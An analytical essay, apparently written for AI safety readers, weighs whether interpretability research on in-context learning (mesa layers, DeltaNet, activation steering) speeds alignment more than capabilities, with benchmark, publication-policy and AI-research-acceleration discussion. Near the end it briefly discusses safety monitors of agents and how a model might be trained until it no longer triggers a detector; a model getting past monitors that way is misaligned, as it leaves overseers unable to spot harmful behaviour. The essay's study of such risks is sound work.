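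The results don't suggest that the weakness will disappear in larger models. The transformer's lead on recall was 10.7 points in the middle-sized models and 10.5 in the largest, while MesaNet's lead over the best earlier recurrent design shrank from 2.8 points to 1.3. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the models tested were much smaller than commercial ones.

MesaNet also needs extra computation, which von Oswald and colleagues call its biggest shortcoming. Each step of its solver takes roughly as much arithmetic as a linear attention layer, and they normally used 30 steps. When they let the solver stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it took about nine steps on average and the model predicted equally well. Generation was still about as fast as with other recurrent layers, because moving data in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

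### Fast weights came first

In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with fast weights, which change as the network reads its input while the ordinary weights stay fixed. The fast weights store associations between keys and values, which makes them very similar to the temporary linear model that von Oswald and colleagues later found in trained transformers. In the paper that introduced the mesa layer, they call that model an "implicit type" of fast weights.

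Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber made the connection to transformers explicit in 2021, with a paper called *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. They showed that linear attention adds each new association to the memory without checking what is already there. Their alternative, DeltaNet, first computes what the memory would return for the new key and then corrects the error:

$$\Phi_t = \Phi_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \Phi_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

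This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the latest pair. The rule itself, known as the delta rule, dates from 1960. Its effect is visible in the regression example with $\beta_t = 0.1$ and a memory that starts at zero:

| Layer | Prediction for 3 after seeing both pairs once | After seeing them three times |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| DeltaNet | 2.76 | 5.06 |
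| Mesa layer without a penalty | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Linear attention keeps adding the same associations and overshoots the correct answer, 6. DeltaNet adds less as its error shrinks, so it approaches 6 gradually. The mesa layer fits all the pairs at once and reaches 6 as soon as it has processed them.

DeltaNet appeared before both Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads and von Oswald and colleagues' work on gradient descent in transformers. It had an explicit error-correcting step inside a layer, so thinking of one didn't require reverse-engineering a transformer. Replacing that step with an exact solution was a natural next move for anyone who knew least squares. Garnelo and Czarnecki published nearly the same formula in 2023, for models that don't process tokens from left to right. In 2025, while von Oswald and colleagues were working on MesaNet, a Google team led by Ali Behrouz produced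 Atlas, which includes a version of the mesa layer that uses only recent tokens.

These precedents make it unlikely that interpretability was necessary for MesaNet, but it probably saved some time, perhaps a few years at most. The mathematics had been available for decades before anyone used it in a language model, and evidence that transformers were already approximating least squares was a good reason to try it. Atlas also isn't a fully independent discovery if its designers knew about the first mesa layer.

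Architecture research has also influenced interpretability, and some of the knowledge from interpretability that could now improve architectures originally came from it. When von Oswald and colleagues developed their account of in-context learning, they had linear attention and fast weights to work with, and Schlag and colleagues had already described linear attention as a memory that learns from its input.

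### Changing how networks train

A later project applied the same ideas to the training process itself. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from a known fact about any linear layer trained by gradient descent. After $T$ training steps, its output for a new input $q$ is

$$W_T q = W_0 q + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,(x_t^\top q),$$

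where $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $v_t$ is the error signal multiplied by the learning rate. The sum is linear attention over the whole training history. Von Oswald and colleagues had used this algebra to explain how attention can imitate training, and here it describes training as a form of attention.

If ordinary training corresponds to linear attention, then better versions of linear attention should correspond to better training methods. Schlegel and colleagues derived optimisers from DeltaNet and MesaNet and report that they perform competitively with Muon, a recent optimiser. A much better optimiser would matter more than one new layer, since it could speed up the training of many kinds of network. But these optimisers only roughly match Muon, which was developed without this approach. The team also shows that their derivation leads to an optimiser that others had recently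 proposed without it.

### Layers in released models

Of the designs in this family, the delta rule has the strongest evidence of continued use in large models. In 2024 Yang and colleagues found a way to train DeltaNet on many tokens in parallel, and Gated DeltaNet then added a number that lets old associations fade. *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper about running Gated DeltaNet on very long texts, cites an April 2026 post in which Alibaba's Qwen team presented fast code for this layer, as well as reports on the Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.8-Next and Kimi K3 models. *Complex KDA* (2026) analyses a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Large Qwen and Kimi models therefore probably use delta-rule layers, although citations and a layer's name aren't enough to establish how many such layers a particular model has or how much they contribute.

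If so, Chan's reply needs qualifying, because large released models now use a kind of layer closely related to this research. That doesn't show that interpretability led to its use. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026), which proposes another change to these layers, cites a line of work that runs from Schlag and colleagues through the parallel DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet to a 2025 report on the Kimi Linear architecture. All of this work is about designing better layers rather than reverse-engineering trained transformers. The designers at Qwen and Kimi may have had other influences, but they could have followed this line of work without reading anything about induction heads or learned optimisers.

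None of this evidence shows that a leading model uses H3, Hyena or a mesa layer, so Chan's claim still holds for the designs whose papers credit interpretability. It can't be applied confidently to every company, though, because some of the largest developers publish little about their architectures. Google in particular has easy access to MesaNet, because most of the people who built it work there.

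### Training an agent through its activations

The clearest recent gain came from interpretability methods, not a new kind of attention. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which an agent has to visit coloured locations in a set order. One version used a grid and the other a simulated four-legged robot. They first trained models to predict the actions of other agents doing simpler versions of the tasks. The data didn't reveal which location an agent was heading for.

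The grid model inferred this from context. A linear probe could read the current destination from its activations, and did so more accurately as the agent's path provided more evidence. The team then tested whether they could control both models through their activations. For each destination they trained a small matrix $U$, and while the model was running they changed its activations $e$ by

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

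Switching between these matrices in the right order made the models complete sequences that were longer than any in training and in orders that training had not included. Control worked best in the middle of the network, whereas the probes worked well up to the last layer, so a goal can evidently be read well in some layers where it is harder to change.

A second network removed the need for labels by learning to produce the matrices itself and to decide when to switch between them. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the agent's changes of destination. The team then used reinforcement learning to choose among these internal controls instead of the usual individual movements.

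The agent received a reward only after completing a whole sequence. Choosing movements at random from the trained model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so a standard method had almost no rewards to learn from. That method and the others in the comparison still failed after a million attempts. Reinforcement learning on the internal controls reached a high success rate in both versions of the task.

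Kobayashi and colleagues describe their probes and interventions as common techniques in mechanistic interpretability, so this gain can clearly be credited to that field. The interventions were also central to the method, which makes this a better case than H3 or MesaNet for saying that the gain required interpretability research. The team needed to know that the activations represented an agent's destination in a form they could control, but not how the models inferred it. They found the best layer by trying several. Taufeeque and colleagues had also improved a network by intervening on it, strengthening the weights that extend its plans so that it solved larger Sokoban levels, but they had first traced its algorithm.

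It is again unclear whether the method would work at larger scale. The tasks were built from a few reusable parts, which suits a method that looks for such parts. The team warns that the size of the advantage partly reflects this controlled setting. They suggest trying the method on reasoning in large language models, where the subgoals are much less obvious than coloured squares. If it worked there, it would be a far more important capability gain than any of the new layers, because companies already use reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems.

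## Does the research speed up alignment more than capabilities?

Nobody has measured whether research on in-context learning speeds up alignment more than capabilities, and the common arguments on both sides are weaker than they seem. Both effects have been small so far, so the answer depends mostly on how likely a future finding is to have a large effect, and on whether it would speed up alignment or capabilities more.

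### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. The policy doesn't require anyone to stop a technology permanently. For example, if people will eventually develop both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it, they are much better off developing the vaccine first.

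Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, cite climate change as a precedent, since governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and favoring ones that defend against it, make the risky technology safer or replace it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the much older example of Mo Zi's followers in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make wars of aggression impractical.

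Sandbrink and colleagues say that the policy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and treat the policy as one way to generate options rather than a replacement for wider governance. The effects of research on in-context learning are hard to foresee because the same paper can help one reader build a monitor and another build a faster network.

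### A simple model of spare time

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let spare time be the time until AI becomes dangerously capable, minus the time alignment research still needs:

$$S = T_{\text{capability}} - T_{\text{alignment}}$$

If dangerous capability is 60 months away and alignment needs another 57, there are 3 months to spare. A finding that saves alignment $a$ months and brings capability forward by $c$ months changes spare time to

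$$(T_{\text{capability}} - c) - (T_{\text{alignment}} - a) = S + a - c.$$

The finding helps if $a$ is greater than $c$. With $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, spare time rises from 3 months to 4, even though dangerous capability arrives sooner.

Nobody knows $a$ or $c$ in advance, so a researcher has to weigh them by their probabilities. Suppose a finding has a 30 per cent chance of saving alignment 2 months and a 5 per cent chance of bringing capability forward by 6 months. The expected benefit is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ months and the expected harm is $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ months, for an expected net gain of 0.3 months, or about nine days. The expected net effect becomes negative if the chance of the capability gain exceeds 10 per cent. A finding that will probably do no harm can therefore still do more harm than good in expectation.

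The model leaves out several things that could reverse its answer. It gives every month equal weight, although what matters most is whether alignment is ready in time. If alignment would otherwise be ready 5 months early, the finding in the example can only do harm, because alignment doesn't need another 2 months but losing 6 could make it a month late. If alignment would otherwise be a month late, the finding can only help, because gaining 2 months could make it ready in time, while losing 6 would only make it later.

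The model also treats the two schedules as independent. Some safety researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term problems. If so, advancing capabilities would also shorten the remaining alignment work. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) reject this as a reason to advance capabilities, arguing that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to study now and can wait for others to build the stronger models.

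A finding may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner without any engineer using it, because of how people react to it. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling models through their activations, acknowledges that its own success might make people worry less about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder.

Finally, $a$ and $c$ should include only effects that would not have happened anyway. If another team would have published the same result three months later, the finding can't have moved either schedule by much more than three months. This matters for the architectures linked to in-context learning, because the delta rule and fast weights had been available long before anyone found gradient descent inside a transformer.

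### Do the numbers of researchers favour alignment?

One argument for a net benefit is that far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities. Suppose that 100 people work on alignment and 10,000 on capabilities. One more researcher's output adds 1 per cent to alignment research but only 0.01 per cent to capabilities research, so work that helps both equally should speed up alignment by a larger proportion.

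The weakness of this argument is that anyone can read a published finding. Suppose alignment has 100 researchers and capabilities has 10,000, all of them read the finding, and one in every 100 turns it into a result worth a year of one researcher's work. Alignment then gains one such result and capabilities gains 100. Each gain is 1 per cent of what the field produces in a year, so the finding speeds up both fields by the same proportion.

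Headcount therefore doesn't settle the question without assumptions about what readers do with a finding. If the 100 capabilities researchers all have the same idea, it counts only once, which favours alignment. But a single good architecture can benefit everyone who trains a model, so it may be worth far more than a year of one person's work.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the forum post about H3 and Hyena, argued that readers are more likely to find a use for the research in capabilities than in alignment, because capabilities research is easier and more crowded. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because a problem may be easy when there are many ways to solve it, and one more would then add little, whereas a single workable approach could help enormously with a harder problem that nobody has found a way to solve.

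The history of the mesa layer fits this reply fairly well. Engineers who wanted an efficient alternative to attention already had several, including DeltaNet, so the mesa layer gave them only a small improvement. Alignment researchers have no reliable method for reading a language model's objective, so a finding that gave them one would be much more valuable. But research on in-context learning hasn't yet produced such a method, and until it does, it won't have this advantage.

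A later commenter on the same post thought that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability would be good for alignment, since they would probably have done something less useful otherwise. This benefit doesn't depend on what they discover, though it would be smaller if they chose the parts of interpretability most likely to improve the systems they used to work on.

### Does the same knowledge serve both ends?

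Some interpretability researchers doubt that anyone can separate the research's effect on alignment from its effect on capabilities. In their view, people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. One of them argues that a tool that explained the Go-playing program AlphaGo well enough for someone to rewrite it by hand as ordinary code would probably help capabilities a great deal. But serious progress on alignment needs tools of about that quality, and present tools do little harm only because they explain too little to be of much use to anyone.

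If the effects are exactly proportional, then $c = ka$ for some fixed number $k$, and a finding changes spare time by

$$a - c = (1-k)\,a.$$

Given proportionality, whether the research helps depends on $k$. Every finding helps if $k$ is 0.5 but does harm if $k$ is 2, and better research only makes the benefit or harm larger. People who hold this view often add that building a powerful optimiser is easier than directing one at a chosen target. If so, anyone who solved alignment would already have learned most of what they needed to build the dangerous system, and their readers could use that knowledge before alignment was finished.

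The experiments on small networks suggest that $k$ varies widely between findings. For example, knowing the Sokoban network's planning algorithm helped Taufeeque and colleagues more with strengthening the network than with redirecting its boxes. A detector that uses a model's intermediate predictions to spot planted instructions helps alignment more than capabilities, because it can flag those instructions without making the model better at anything else.

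The claim of proportionality is therefore more plausible for interpretability as a whole, over many years, than for a single result. Its defenders reasonably reply that nobody can tell in advance whether a result will help alignment or capabilities more. The researchers who studied induction heads were trying to explain how models use their context, and they could hardly have known that their work would help inspire a layer without standard attention.

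### How much does the track record prove?

Supporters of interpretability research often point out that it has had almost no effect on the capabilities of leading systems. There is no good evidence that any leading model uses H3, Hyena or MesaNet, which is consistent with this claim.

A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* objected that interpretability had improved alignment just as rarely, and that papers using it to improve capabilities were more numerous and better. Others responded with examples of alignment methods that came from interpretability or closely related work, such as steering a model by adding a vector to its activations. They also thought it unfair to judge research by its immediate uses when it aims at a complete understanding of networks. One of them accepted that the field had done little for safety so far, but argued that anyone this pessimistic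 about its benefits should be equally pessimistic about its ability to improve capabilities.

The record is less reassuring because interpretability has done little for either alignment or capabilities. If the reason is that its tools are immature, the record is very weak evidence about what good tools would do, since it would look much the same whether their eventual effect was good or bad.

The record is also short. Suppose researchers had published 30 important findings and none had led to a major capability gain. If each finding had a 10 per cent chance of leading to one, the chance that none would is about 4 per cent, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. At 5 per cent each, it is about 21 per cent. So 30 harmless findings would only just be good evidence that the risk was below 10 per cent, the point at which the finding in the spare-time example starts to do harm. This also assumes that future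 findings will resemble past ones, which is false if the objection about immaturity is right.

Lawrence Chan had argued in the same discussion that no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted. But he acknowledged that because so few gains last, each case provides very little information, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect. When someone asked which additions to the structure of neural networks had lasted, a reply listed three besides attention: residual connections (adding each layer's update to the existing vector instead of replacing it), layer normalisation and better ways of encoding position. Interpretability may have contributed nothing to any of them, but they show that a small change in design can spread widely.

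### The fear about locating optimisers

The concern most relevant to in-context learning also comes from a commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, who worried about research that locates the optimisation algorithms inside neural networks. The commenter expected this research to help alignment considerably, and thought alignment might even require it, but called this benefit "inconsequential" compared with the possible gains in capability.

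There is good reason to expect this imbalance. An engineer who finds an optimiser in a network can try to replace it with a faster or more accurate one, then check whether the network's predictions improve. An alignment researcher who finds the same optimiser still has to identify its objective, decide whether that objective matches what people want, and find a way to change it. There is no standard test for any of these steps, so the engineer will often finish first.

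Von Oswald and colleagues came closest to testing whether this research speeds up capabilities when they turned the algorithm they had inferred from transformers into a new layer, the mesa layer. The gain was modest, since the resulting model, MesaNet, only roughly matched a transformer's perplexity. Training had apparently already produced an algorithm so close to the exact one that building it in by hand could add little.

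Planning algorithms may have more room for improvement, as the strengthened Sokoban network suggests, so the fear is more convincing for optimisers that choose actions than for ones that fit a rule to examples. The fear also assumes that someone can locate such an algorithm in a large language model, which no research on in-context learning has done.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the mesa layer, because they would rather have engineers build an optimiser deliberately than have one emerge unnoticed. Knowing that a model learns from its context could also help developers who try to remove a harmful behaviour by deleting the training examples that caused it. If the model assembles a new set of examples from each prompt, as the transformers in these experiments did, it could pick the behaviour up again from its context, and a developer who knew this would test for it. But the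 mesa layer gives people little control over what the whole network aims for, so its benefit to alignment is still as speculative as the large capability gains that the commenter feared.

### Measuring safety and capability separately

Arguments alone don't settle the question, so some researchers propose measuring both effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that anyone who claims to have made AI safer report how much the method improves a safety measure and how much it changes measures of general capability. They call an unintended increase in capability a "capabilities externality". A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it raises safety by more than the increase in capability alone would have.

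Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to flag inputs unlike those it was trained to recognise. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this even if nobody has worked on it, so an engineer could report a safety improvement after only building a more accurate classifier. Other methods improve detection while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, and they want safety researchers to develop these.

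In Halawi and colleagues' experiment on copied errors, removing GPT-J's late attention heads made the model safer with little loss of capability, if safety is measured by accuracy after false examples and capability by accuracy after correct ones. But the result depends on what the capability test covers, and this test didn't measure whether the model could still learn new rules.

Authors don't always quantify the balance between safety and capabilities. *Representation Engineering* includes a list of questions about that balance, but its only answer to how the work improves safety more than capabilities is that it "mainly improves transparency and control".

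### How often safety scores follow capability

Comparing the research's effects on alignment and capabilities works only if safety tests don't largely measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined dozens of benchmarks for this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off capability improvements as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. These results form a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test, which they rescaled so that every test had the same average and spread. They then found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Each model's capability score is its position along that direction:

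$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

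| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
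| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and with the amount of computation used to train a model. For comparison, the average correlation between two of their capability tests was 67.5 per cent. A developer could therefore improve a model's scores on many safety benchmarks just by training a larger model. But more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more dangerous knowledge, so greater capability does not necessarily make a model safer overall.

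A correlation across models doesn't show how an intervention affects a single model, however. For example, the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models, because it rewards both being right and having the right level of confidence. The score may still isolate the effect of adjusting confidence if a researcher compares two ways of doing so in the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but don't expect researchers to keep holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures designed to separate calibration from accuracy, such as root-mean-square calibration error, which had only a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy.

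Later studies support the advice to check each benchmark, but they also make the results of those checks harder to interpret. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences. Ren and colleagues had tested the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark. Whether safety and capability appear separate can therefore depend on which tests a researcher counts as measures of each.

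*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found problems that correlations can hide. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour by an agent, a program that always answered "unsafe" scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe cases to some degree. Across seven models, R-Judge scores also seemed to conflict with scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.64), but the conflict disappeared across 18 models (+0.02). Many interpretability experiments cover fewer than seven models, so an apparent trade-off in one of them would be weak evidence of a real one.

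Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They confirmed that some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour are more closely related to capability than to each other. For instance, one widely reported bias test ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Its questions describe an ambiguous situation, and a model can choose the stereotyped answer because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

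Refusing harmful requests was a clear exception, but models that did better at this tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that sounded risky. Two benchmarks also tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model to grade the answers, and this predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

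None of these studies measured whether interpretability advances safety more than capabilities. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Even a good benchmark would measure only a method's effect on the model being tested, and the larger risk comes from what readers build later. Olsson and colleagues explained existing models and released no better one, so a before-and-after test of their 2022 work would probably have found no capability gain. But by December of that year, researchers had used the explanation to design a new architecture, H3. Measurements can help to estimate $a$ and $c$ for a finished method, but researchers still have to guess how others will use a new explanation.

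## Under what conditions does the balance favour alignment?

A finding about in-context learning is more likely to help alignment on balance if it concerns a model's goals, holds in the large models people use, and comes with a working safety tool. The balance also depends on how soon others would have made the finding, who learns of it first, and how near dangerous AI is. No study has tested these conditions, so the case for each is an inference from how earlier findings spread.

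### Objectives or learning efficiency

Findings about a model's objectives tend to help alignment more than capabilities. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban agent partly because they noticed that its scores for routes seemed to leave out the cost of each step. That fact is of little use to an engineer who wants a stronger network. Capabilities tend to benefit more from findings about learning efficiency, because an engineer can build the learning procedure into a layer and soon see whether predictions improve.

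The line between alignment and capabilities research isn't sharp. A commenter on AI safety researcher Nate Soares's 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that effective alignment research is almost by definition capabilities research, since being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful ability. This is a fair point about methods that set an objective, because customers also want a model to stick to the task they gave it. It applies less to detectors, which leave a model's abilities as they are.

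### Evidence from large models

Confirming a finding in large models probably raises its value to alignment more than its value to capabilities. A monitor that relies on a mechanism works only if the monitored model uses that mechanism, but an engineer designing a layer needs only a promising idea, because tests on text will show whether the layer works. For example, research on induction heads helped to inspire the H3 layer, even though larger models turned out to rely mainly on other heads for few-shot tasks. A finding known only from small networks therefore tends to favour capabilities, and the clearest results on in-context learning come from such networks.

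Engineers may also become more interested in results from large models. Another commenter on Soares's post relayed the argument that trial and error with architectures gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers will turn to interpretability for ideas instead. The commenter wasn't sure that AI progress works this way.

### Timing and rediscovery

A safety tool has to be ready before it is needed. Suppose engineers use a finding to build a faster layer in 3 months, but safety researchers take 18 months to turn it into a working monitor. For the 15 months in between, the finding only speeds up capabilities. If dangerous AI arrives in that period, the monitor will be too late. Researchers can close the gap by finishing the monitor before they publish the finding.

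If others would eventually make the same finding, publishing it does less to advance both alignment and capabilities, but the two reductions aren't necessarily equal. Suppose a finding would save alignment research 4 months and bring dangerous capability forward by 4 months if nobody else were going to make it. If engineers would have found the part they need a month later anyway, publication brings capability forward by about 1 month at most. If alignment researchers would have needed another two years, they still gain the full 4 months, so the net benefit is about 3 months. This pattern seems likely for in-context learning, because many teams are looking for alternatives to attention that need less compute, and far fewer are looking for ways to read a model's objective.

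Giving safety researchers the finding first helps only if they use the time to build something. It is also harder than it sounds, because many interpretability researchers work for companies that train leading models, and a result shared only with safety teams may still easily reach the people who design the next architecture.

### How near dangerous capability is

The latest evidence suggests that research is accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though humans remained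 in control of the work. The estimate covers one company, and METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

Days later, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability improvement. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models rather than on observations of current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are about the speed of research and do not give a date for dangerous AI.

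If dangerous capability is decades away, a basic finding has a good chance of helping alignment, because researchers have time to turn it into a tool. If dangerous capability is a year away, most basic findings will do little for either alignment or capabilities. The value of a result then depends on how quickly people can use it. A developer can add a detector to a model that is already running, but usually can't use a new kind of layer until the next model is trained from scratch. A short deadline therefore favours safety tools that are nearly finished, but not research that might lead to such tools later.

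### Three hypothetical findings

Suppose researchers make three advances that each work in large language models: a faster layer for in-context regression, a detector for changes in a model's objective during a conversation, and a general method for locating learned optimisers. The judgements in the table are inferences from the conditions above.

| Condition | Regression layer | Objective detector | Optimiser locator |
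|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Learning efficiency | Objectives | The algorithm, but not its objective |
| Is a safety use ready? | Only a minor one | Yes, if false alarms are rare | Only for choosing which models to test |
| Would others soon find it? | Probably | Less likely | Unlikely |
| Who could use it at once? | Anyone training a model | Anyone running a model | Mainly engineers |
| What if danger is near? | Little time to reach leading models | Developers can add it quickly | Little time to build on it |
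| Likely balance | Slightly against alignment | For alignment | Uncertain |

A version of MesaNet whose solver needed two steps instead of about nine would use much less computation but would probably still trail transformers at recall. Alignment would gain almost nothing, because people can already calculate each example's effect on the current, slower layer. The harm would also be small, mainly because another team would probably find a similar shortcut.

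The detector would be useful in cases like Gemini's misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It wouldn't need to control the behaviour, so a vector like the one from Liu and colleagues might be a starting point. Their vector identified the dangerous prompts but couldn't reliably change the answers.

False alarms could still make the detector useless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a harmful change of objective, and the detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real. Many of the false alarms might come from users who had legitimately asked for something new. Developers already have to sort through many alerts. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that an Anthropic system that monitors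 the company's own research agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers.

The detector would have some commercial value too, since it could help keep an agent on task during long jobs. If its details were public, a developer might train a model until it no longer triggered the detector, without removing the behaviour the detector was meant to find. The designers could guard against this by keeping some test cases private when they publish the method.

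The optimiser locator is the hardest to judge. Engineers could immediately try to strengthen any optimiser it found, while safety researchers would still have to work out the optimiser's objective. The balance would shift towards alignment if the locator came with a reliable way to identify objectives, or if safety researchers had exclusive access to it for long enough to develop one.

### Who should see the results?

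In 2023 Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, recommended that the more a result could help capabilities relative to alignment, the smaller its first audience should be. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it in a public archive, or submit it to a major conference. Chan and Hobbhahn saw very little risk in another example of a known circuit and not much in detection methods such as probes. They worried more about fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks. They also advised caution by default, because nobody can take a finding back once others have read it.

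Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, wanted interpretability researchers to keep private any results that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to such results and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected the field to produce them before it could make AI safe. He preferred a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

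Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that choosing what to work on mattered more than choosing whom to share it with. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researchers should usually have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that included academics, and accepted that some of its work would help capabilities. He thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse researchers without making anyone safer, but that it was still worth asking whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without helping anyone understand models.

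These policies would probably lead to similar decisions about the detector and the faster layer. All of them would allow the detector to be published in some form, and the faster layer offers alignment researchers little reason to work on it. The policies would differ over the optimiser locator. Nanda might well think it worth pursuing openly, because it would greatly improve understanding of models. Hobbhahn and Chan's policy would start by sharing it with a small circle, and Soares's would keep it inside the network.

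Researchers choose projects before they know the results, so choosing carefully can't protect against unexpected findings. Graded release can, but only if someone recognises the danger in time. People disagreed even about one of Nanda's studies, on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. One safety researcher thought the study had some chance of eventually improving capabilities, though he expected it to help alignment more. Nanda considered this kind of work among the least worrying because it was about toy models.

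Predicting each finding's effect matters because a few findings probably account for most of the total. Suppose one finding in 100 would do nearly all the harm, and an experienced reviewer picking the ten riskiest would include it half the time. Restricting those ten would hold back at least nine findings that would do little harm, and the harmful one would still be released half the time. Restricting more findings would catch it more often, but would keep more useful work from alignment researchers.

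### The cost of secrecy

A commenter on Soares's post argued that people underestimate this downside when they think of interpretability as a search for one big insight. Interpretability research also produces software, which improves as thousands of users report problems and make small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving 6 months sooner if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their models. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers stopped working in public, the fastest-moving teams would increasingly be ones that expected alignment to take care of itself.

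It is also unclear how a closed community would share research across organisations. When asked about this, one supporter of secrecy admitted to having mainly a single research group in mind. Independent researchers and small organisations would lose the most if sharing were limited in that way.

Secrecy also makes claims harder to check, as in METR's recent study of Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR wrote about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would risk giving others a "road map" for going faster. Soares makes the same argument about interpretability. McCandlish also said that the information was commercially sensitive, and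 outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

### When AI systems do the research

Most arguments about publication were made in 2023 and assume that people will read a finding and decide what to do with it. AI systems increasingly do some of this work. Raj reports Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a brief instruction while a human supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

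AI systems could shorten the time between the publication of a mechanism and its use in a new architecture. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce published results from the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. This is only indirect evidence, because reproducing a result is much easier than designing something better. But a team that can reproduce an experiment quickly can also start changing it sooner. Even if safety researchers had a three-month head start, engineers outside the group might catch up within weeks of publication.

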